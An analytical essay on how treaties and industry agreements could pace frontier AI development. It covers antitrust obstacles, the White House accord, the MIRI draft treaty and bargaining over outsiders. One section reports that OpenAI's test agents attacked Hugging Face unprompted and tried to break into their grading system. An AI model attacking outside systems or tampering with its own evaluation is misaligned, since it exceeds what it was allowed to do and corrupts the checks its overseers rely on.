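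An invented example shows when such an offer is worth something. Suppose a developer gains 20 if it and all its rivals slow down, loses 60 if it slows down and any rival does not, and breaks even if it keeps racing. If q is the chance that all its rivals will slow down, it should join them when 20q is at least 60(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.75. If three rivals decide independently and each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all three do is about 73 per cent, just below that threshold. Inspections could solve this problem by raising q.

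Now suppose the developer would gain 30 by racing ahead while everyone else held back. It would then do better by cheating even if it were certain that its rivals would comply, so its offer to slow down would be a bluff. Inspecting its rivals would not be enough to make it comply. The others would also have to inspect the developer and penalize cheating heavily enough that it would do better by complying.

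Outsiders cannot see which of these situations Anthropic is in. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the policy's conditions have been met, and its board can change the text. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. That reaction makes a future bargain harder, because rivals asked to slow down will remember that Anthropic rewrote an earlier promise before its hardest part applied.

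### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed three steps to slow AI progress. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, without asking for anything in return, though he wanted governments to require it of other companies.

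Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

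Altman's quick response shows that a company can sometimes get a rival to match a promise by making it first. It helped that the promise was less demanding than a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

The second step needed government help because, Amodei wrote, some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

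### Why a joint pause might be illegal

American courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead explains that a pact to stop developing and releasing AI models looks very much like one of these.

The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides alone to pause, there is no agreement to condemn. Separate contracts with the same auditor, which tests models and tells companies when to pause, are easier to defend than a formal pact between the companies. But one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A formal pact carries the greatest risk, and the features that would help rivals trust it, such as inspections, duties to notify and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed.

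A safety defence might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", meaning attempts by established companies to keep out challengers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

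Lehane and Amodei were probably talking about different things. OpenAI's talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, with no broad agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Companies can more easily justify warning each other about a security flaw than agreeing when to release their products. Similarly, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, but the reported summary mentions no joint limits on the pace of development.

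Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing cyber threat information as a model, but warns that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

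The form of any legal protection would matter, as it did with the promises to Seoul and Saigon. The Justice Department could issue guidance on how current officials meant to enforce the law, but that guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress would be much more reliable. Congress could also require every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed certain thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

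Amodei would accept that solution. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. This makes his request for antitrust help a weak example of holding out. He wanted the joint limits and asked the government to remove an obstacle to them, while Rhee disliked the armistice and asked for compensation for accepting it.

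Critics see a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and help established ones. Anthropic's own policy gives the critics some support, since the company's promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead. Anthropic would reply that falling behind careless rivals would make everyone less safe. Both motives would lead to the same policy, so readers cannot tell from the proposal alone which matters more to the company.

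The argument was still unresolved on November 17, 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*. The paper asked contributors whether existing law already allowed competitors to coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons or whether they needed special protection.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page text, companies should set up internal controls on dangerous capabilities and an internal team to check them, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee everything. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later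 become law.

Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports from Semafor and Politico that the idea came out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

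The accord has no penalties or timetable, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop new models. Zuckerberg, who had doubted the need for a slowdown, had helped write an agreement that didn't require one. His motives are not public, and he described the text as a start. But a developer that can draft an agreement doesn't need to obstruct it. States can also use drafting to shape an agreement, as Russia did in 2022 when it tried to write itself a veto over Ukraine's protection, but Meta met far less resistance.

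Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the EU's code, so a general dislike of safety commitments probably does not explain why they didn't sign the accord. Neither is known to have set a condition for signing. The lack of their signatures did not delay the accord, just as missing signatures had not stopped the declarations at the AI summits.

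The accord depends on the companies' goodwill. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry would police itself, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. He suggested a committee might oversee the industry, but it was unclear who would sit on it or whether companies would have to follow its decisions.

### Can Washington act as a patron?

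A developer that cannot bargain with a foreign government may hope that its own government will bargain for it. Bertuzzi reported that when the EU published its first list of signatories to the code in August 2025, the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies had a choice, although the lighter scrutiny promised to signatories put some pressure on them.

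Washington was also negotiating with the EU over trade. In a joint statement that August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

In November 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. He complained mostly about how the EU treated large technology companies in general. A few days earlier, the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

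American pressure may have contributed to that proposal, since Washington had been complaining for months. But European businesses also wanted a delay, and the proposal came before Lutnick made his offer in Brussels. The proposal also mainly concerned duties other than those covered by the code Meta had rejected. The evidence shows that the American government acted as a patron for its technology companies and that the EU made at least one digital concession in a trade deal, but not that the EU weakened its AI rules in exchange for lower tariffs.

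A home government bargaining for AI developers has its own priorities, just as Iran did when it bargained for Hezbollah. Washington negotiated steel tariffs and AI rules together, so it could have given up one to gain on the other. It may also misjudge what its companies want. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code that the administration criticised.

A developer's relationship with its patron also differs from Hezbollah's with Iran because the American government regulates the companies it defends abroad. When the companies asked for an antitrust exemption, Washington objected. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to stop the release of dangerous models, while Trump favoured light regulation. A developer that wants stricter rules than its government does cannot expect that government to demand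 them from other countries.

### When an AI system does what nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei recounts that they also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

Kydd and Walter's model suggests how such an incident might affect an agreement between states, though this inference is new and nobody has tested it on AI companies. In their model, an attack destroys the most trust when the other side believes the moderates could have prevented it. Here the home government takes the place of the moderates. A foreign government that sees an American company's agents break into computers will ask whether Washington could not prevent it or did not really try.

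Suppose a foreign government is 50 per cent confident that Washington sincerely means to control its developers. If the government thinks Washington has the power to control them, it might put the chance of a serious incident in a given year at 10 per cent if Washington is sincere and 40 per cent if it is not. An incident would then lower its confidence to 20 per cent. If it thinks Washington has little power over developers, it might put those chances at 35 and 40 per cent, and an incident would lower its confidence only to about 47 per cent.

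This gives governments an incentive to avoid having the power to block dangerous models. If Congress gave officials that power, as Amodei wants, other states would have more reason to blame the US government when something went wrong. A government without it would lose less trust after an incident, but its promises would be less credible from the start because it could not make its companies keep them. For an agreement that limits AI development, that lack of credibility is a worse problem than the added blame.

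The comparison between AI developers and violent spoilers is flawed in several ways. The extremists Kydd and Walter describe want to wreck the talks, but OpenAI did not order the break-in and had no evident reason to want one, so calling the company a spoiler would be misleading. A company that secretly trained a model above an agreed limit would be more like a spoiler, though it would probably be seeking profit and might prefer the agreement to survive so that its rivals stayed bound.

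The victims also differ. The extremists attack the side that the moderates are negotiating with, whereas in July one American company's agents attacked another business. An incident that damaged a Chinese power grid would be a better test of the inference.

An AI incident may even encourage cooperation, because rivals who fear the same accident have a reason to work together that the targets of a deliberate attack lack. Bombings in the model make a government less willing to continue the talks, but Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for seeking coordination.

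## How can an agreement limit what outsiders can extract?

Governments can draft a treaty that depends less on any one outsider, although they cannot bypass a reluctant state by passing a law, as they can with a company. Five drafting choices matter most: who must ratify before the treaty takes effect, whether members decide by consensus, whether they restrict trade with non-parties, whether outsiders can join later, and whether a concession to one outsider must be open to others.

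| Treaty | Needed for entry into force | Participation | Main absentees | Main cost of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption | 198 parties | None | Members gave up trade with non-parties and later paid poorer countries to comply |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Any 40 ratifications | About 160 parties | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | The ban does not bind several of the strongest armies |
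| Cluster-munition treaty, 2008 | Any 30 ratifications | About 110 parties | The same six | The same |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Any 50 ratifications | 95 signatories | Every nuclear-armed state | The ban binds no state that has the weapons |

### Who must ratify first?

If a treaty names the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, as the nuclear test ban treaty does, each of them gets a veto. Negotiators can avoid this by requiring a set number of ratifications from any states instead. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties did this, and both entered into force less than two years after they opened for signature.

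A treaty that takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it can start without the states it most needs. Finke points out that no state with nuclear weapons has signed the nuclear weapons ban, which has been in force since 2021.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 16*. The protocol therefore could not begin without most of the big consumers. But a weighted threshold can give a state a veto even if the treaty doesn't name that state. Under a two-thirds rule, any state or group with more than a third of the total can block the treaty. Russia got its veto over the Kyoto Protocol in much the same way.

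An AI treaty would face the same choice. If any 30 states could bring a cap on training into force, the treaty might take effect without covering any frontier developer. A threshold based on computing power would prevent that, but the United States probably has enough of the world's AI chips to block the treaty alone. One compromise is to let lighter duties, such as reporting large data centres, begin once a set number of states have joined, and to start the stricter limits only when the leading AI states have joined. This would give the leading states a veto over the limits, which they would have in practice anyway, without giving one to smaller states.

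### Do decisions need consensus?

In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on tighter rules for landmines but did not ban them. The convention works by consensus, and its talks on autonomous weapons have since stalled. In October 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds majority.

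The United States joined those talks late and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, where it was committed to defending the South, and the option of a nine-year delay. These were security demands, and the other states badly wanted its signature. Much like Stedman's "departing train", they refused and went ahead without the United States.

Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, after the consensus forum failed to agree on negotiations. The United States stayed away, but some of its allies took part and obtained a clause that lets them fight alongside states that still use the weapons. The United States therefore had some influence, through its allies, on a treaty it did not intend to join.

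Supporters got complete bans by leaving the consensus forum, but countries that did not join the bans kept their weapons. Russia has used both kinds of banned weapon in Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat. Russia thus weakened the treaty without demanding anything from its members.

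This design suits some AI agreements better than others. The 42 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons could write a treaty elsewhere, and their own forces would at least follow it. A country that clears its mines is safer from them whatever its neighbours do, but one that caps its AI training gains much less if the leading developers continue without a cap, because a dangerous system built abroad could still harm it.

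Voting rules also matter after a treaty is in force, when a former outsider that has joined might use its new veto to ask for more. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties must try to reach consensus when they tighten controls on a listed substance, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests naming a subset of signatories whose consent would be enough to move it to the next phase. This would reduce the number of vetoes, but states left out of the subset might demand a place in it.

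### Do non-parties face restrictions?

The original 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that joined could not export the substances to non-parties. The parties also had to list products containing the substances and ban their import from non-parties. They agreed to study whether they could restrict products made with the substances but not containing them, and to stop offering new subsidies for exporting the technology for producing the substances.

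The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* makes the export ban binding on all parties. If a party has not accepted the controls on a substance, the other parties must treat it as an outsider for that substance. A state therefore can't join once and keep its trading rights while ignoring later additions.

Paragraph 8 lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. A state that complies doesn't have to sign to keep trading, so it has less reason to complain of coercion. It can also demand less in return for signing, because the parties mainly need its compliance.

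China and India stayed out at first despite the restrictions, because they wanted help paying for the switch to substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The report *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* proposes that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider a complete ban on imports from non-parties to limit free-riding.

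*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to clear scientific agreement and available alternative technologies. AI development moves faster, and falling behind does more immediate competitive harm. Countries could replace ozone-depleting coolants with other coolants, but frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so restrictions on outsiders would have to outweigh the much larger loss of giving it up.

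Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying states that meet AI safety standards and requiring them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares this to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. The threat of trade restrictions would matter much less to a country that wanted AI for its army than to one that hoped to sell AI services abroad.

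### Can outsiders join later?

Most treaties allow states to join later. States have a reason to wait if latecomers get more than the founders did, but they may never join if latecomers get much less.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a country cannot get better terms by testing one later. The drawback is that India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. The founders of an AI agreement could likewise base a newcomer's chip allowance on the chips it held at a fixed past date. Otherwise, states might build more data centres just before joining.

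### Must others get the same concession?

Suppose the signatories can satisfy one outsider at a cost of 10. If a rule lets four others claim the same terms, the total cost rises to 50. The rule strengthens the signatories in bargaining, because they can truthfully say that an exception would be too expensive. But it also makes it harder to help a single outsider with an unusual and well-founded fear.

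The ozone fund dealt with this by supporting only developing countries whose consumption per person was below a fixed limit. A test based on need lets signatories help several states in the same position without paying everyone who threatens to stay out.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models needed in 2025. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 that year, to be in a declared and monitored facility.

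They start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that Washington and Beijing together could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

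At first, only these two countries would sit on the council that runs the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two MIRI researchers. Its 15-member council could approve an inspection by majority vote. The newer draft leaves fewer governments able to hold out, but each new council member would gain a veto, so a seat would be one of the most valuable things an outsider could demand.

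Neither draft has an article on entry into force, so under the usual presumption all the negotiating states would have to consent before either could take effect. That is manageable for two countries, but if twenty negotiated the text, any one of them could hold it up.

The draft would treat non-parties much more harshly than the Montreal Protocol does. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sales of other advanced chips would need authorisation, and the draft's definition of these includes 28-nanometre chips, a technology more than a decade old. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention that parties could cut off this access too. The draft also encourages parties to look for dangerous AI projects in non-party countries.

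If there were credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence or was about to, a party could take "protective actions" such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other parties would agree not to treat the action as aggression, but the country under attack would not have agreed to this. A party that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face protective actions.

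Unlike existing AI declarations, the MIRI draft would give a non-party good reason to ask for a security guarantee. The parties could promise not to attack its data centres as long as inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The draft has no such general exception for compliant non-parties, but Scher and colleagues suggest inspections without membership for Taiwan, which already has this arrangement for its nuclear facilities.

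### Objections to pressuring outsiders

Pressure can make an outsider more determined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. A country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own, as China has been doing under American export controls. If it fears that other states will bomb its data centres, it may also look for a nuclear-armed patron.

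Watching outsiders is expensive. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Since the draft would not oblige parties to spy on non-parties, most of the cost would fall on the few governments with the satellites and agents to do it.

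Monitoring would also become harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the 10²² at which the draft's monitoring begins. The parties would restrict research to slow this trend, but non-parties would not have accepted those restrictions.

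McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepted binding limits, other nations would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. This objection is strong against an agreement without China, but weaker against one that covers both countries and lets each check the other. McBride and Thierer doubt such checks are possible, because states would need deep access to one another's models and code and are unlikely to get it. The MIRI draft relies mainly on tracking and inspecting chips, which is less intrusive, but inspectors would still see the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators, but persuading them or their government to admit Chinese inspectors would be much harder.

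A leading state might also conclude that it would do better outside the agreement. Aarne and Petrie find that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning an AI race could prefer to join, if it sees enough danger in the race or does not value victory too highly. In an invented example, equal cooperation is worth 1 to the leader, winning 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the leader otherwise wins 80 per cent of the time, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the leader narrowly prefers to join. If winning is worth 2, racing is worth 1.28, and the others would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.28 to bring the leader in. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state could make such an offer.

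### Giving a guarantee without inviting another demand

If an outsider's fear is justified, a guarantee may be the fairest and least burdensome response. But signatories risk the outsider accepting it and then demanding more.

The agreement should tie the guarantee to conduct that both sides can check. They would keep arguing over whether a condition such as "cooperation in good faith" had been met, but could much more easily settle how many chips are at declared sites or whether inspectors got in on the agreed day.

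The signatories can also deliver a concession in stages. If they split a concession worth 24 into six equal parts and the outsider makes a new demand after the second, they have given up only 8 and can stop. The outsider, in turn, worries that the signatories will stop once they have what they want, so it should deliver its side of the bargain in stages too, as Ukraine did. A promise of defence is harder to divide, though a guarantor could start with joint exercises and station troops later.

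If the signatories publish the terms, breaking their promise will be more embarrassing, and other outsiders can see what the recipient did to earn it. Nixon's letters to Thieu were secret, so they had neither advantage. But the next outsider can also learn from published terms what it might ask for, and some compromises are possible only if they stay private. The 1994 agreement on Ukraine's warheads depended on two confidential letters. Signatories to an AI agreement could publish the duties and conditions but keep sensitive details, such as the layout of a data centre, confidential.

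The agreement should list the events that allow the signatories to suspend the guarantee, such as a refusal to admit inspectors for 30 days. It should also state that a new demand does not excuse the outsider from its existing duties. An outsider that resumes obstruction would then risk losing the guarantee.

Each way out gives the signatories flexibility but makes their promise less credible. In the earlier bargaining model, the outsider accepted only if it saw at least a 40 per cent chance that the signatories would keep their word. Suppose its estimate starts at 50 per cent. A narrow list of exceptions might lower that to 45 per cent, and the outsider would still accept. A vague clause about "changed circumstances" might lower it to 35 per cent, and the outsider would refuse.

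Withdrawal from the main agreement involves the same trade-off. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice instead of the four that Finke recommends, which gives the other parties time to confirm that the departing state has given up its large chip clusters. The longer period is more reassuring as long as everyone respects it, but a government that feared an outsider would overtake it within the year might break the agreement instead of waiting. Finke's proposal would also end after five years unless the parties had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. States may find it easier to commit firmly to five years than to an unlimited period.

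### Ten states and an eleventh

Suppose ten states that control most of the supply of advanced chips agree to cap AI training. An eleventh state has skilled engineers and a few thousand chips, and it demands 50,000 more before it will join. It argues that its hospitals and companies would otherwise depend on foreign AI services.

The ten have drafted their treaty with such demands in mind. Any eight of them can bring it into force, and a two-thirds majority can change the cap. Non-parties cannot buy advanced chips unless they accept inspections. New states can join at any time, and any state in a similar position can claim the same terms. The eleventh state therefore has no legal veto, but it could still train a dangerous model.

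In this invented example, the ten think there is a 60 per cent chance that the state wants the chips for ordinary uses, in which case the ten would lose 10 by supplying them. They think there is a 40 per cent chance that the state would use the chips to exceed the cap, in which case they would lose 60. Their expected loss from supplying the chips now is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30.

The ten could instead proceed without the state at a cost of k, which covers denying it chips, watching it and the remaining danger. Or they could wait a year, at a cost of w, while inspectors study how the state uses the chips it already has. If the inspectors learn what the state wants, the ten can supply chips if it wants them for ordinary uses, or bypass it if it would exceed the cap. The expected cost of waiting is w + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × k.

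| Situation | Pay now | Proceed without it | Wait a year | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is hard to bypass (k = 35) and develops slowly (w = 5) | 30 | 35 | 25 | Wait |
| It is hard to bypass (k = 35) and could catch up quickly (w = 15) | 30 | 35 | 35 | Pay |
| It is easy to bypass (k = 15) and develops slowly (w = 5) | 30 | 15 | 17 | Proceed |

The ten may learn less from the year than they hope, because a state that plans to cheat could behave well until the chips arrive. Staged delivery protects them better. If the ten send small batches to inspected sites, so that cheating could cost them only 25, the expected cost of paying now falls to 16. Paying now then has a lower expected cost than waiting in all three situations, though proceeding without the state still costs slightly less in the last.

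The rule about equal terms could change the answer again if two more states qualify for the same chips and pose the same risks. Paying all three would cost 90 without staged delivery. If each extra state adds 10 to the cost of bypassing the first, the ten could proceed without all three for 55 in the second situation. Staged delivery would lower the cost of paying all three to 48, so paying would again be the better choice.

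If the eleventh state were the United States or China, k would be close to the full value of the agreement, and careful drafting would not help the other ten states much. They would do better to negotiate the cap with that state from the start, even if that meant accepting a weaker cap.
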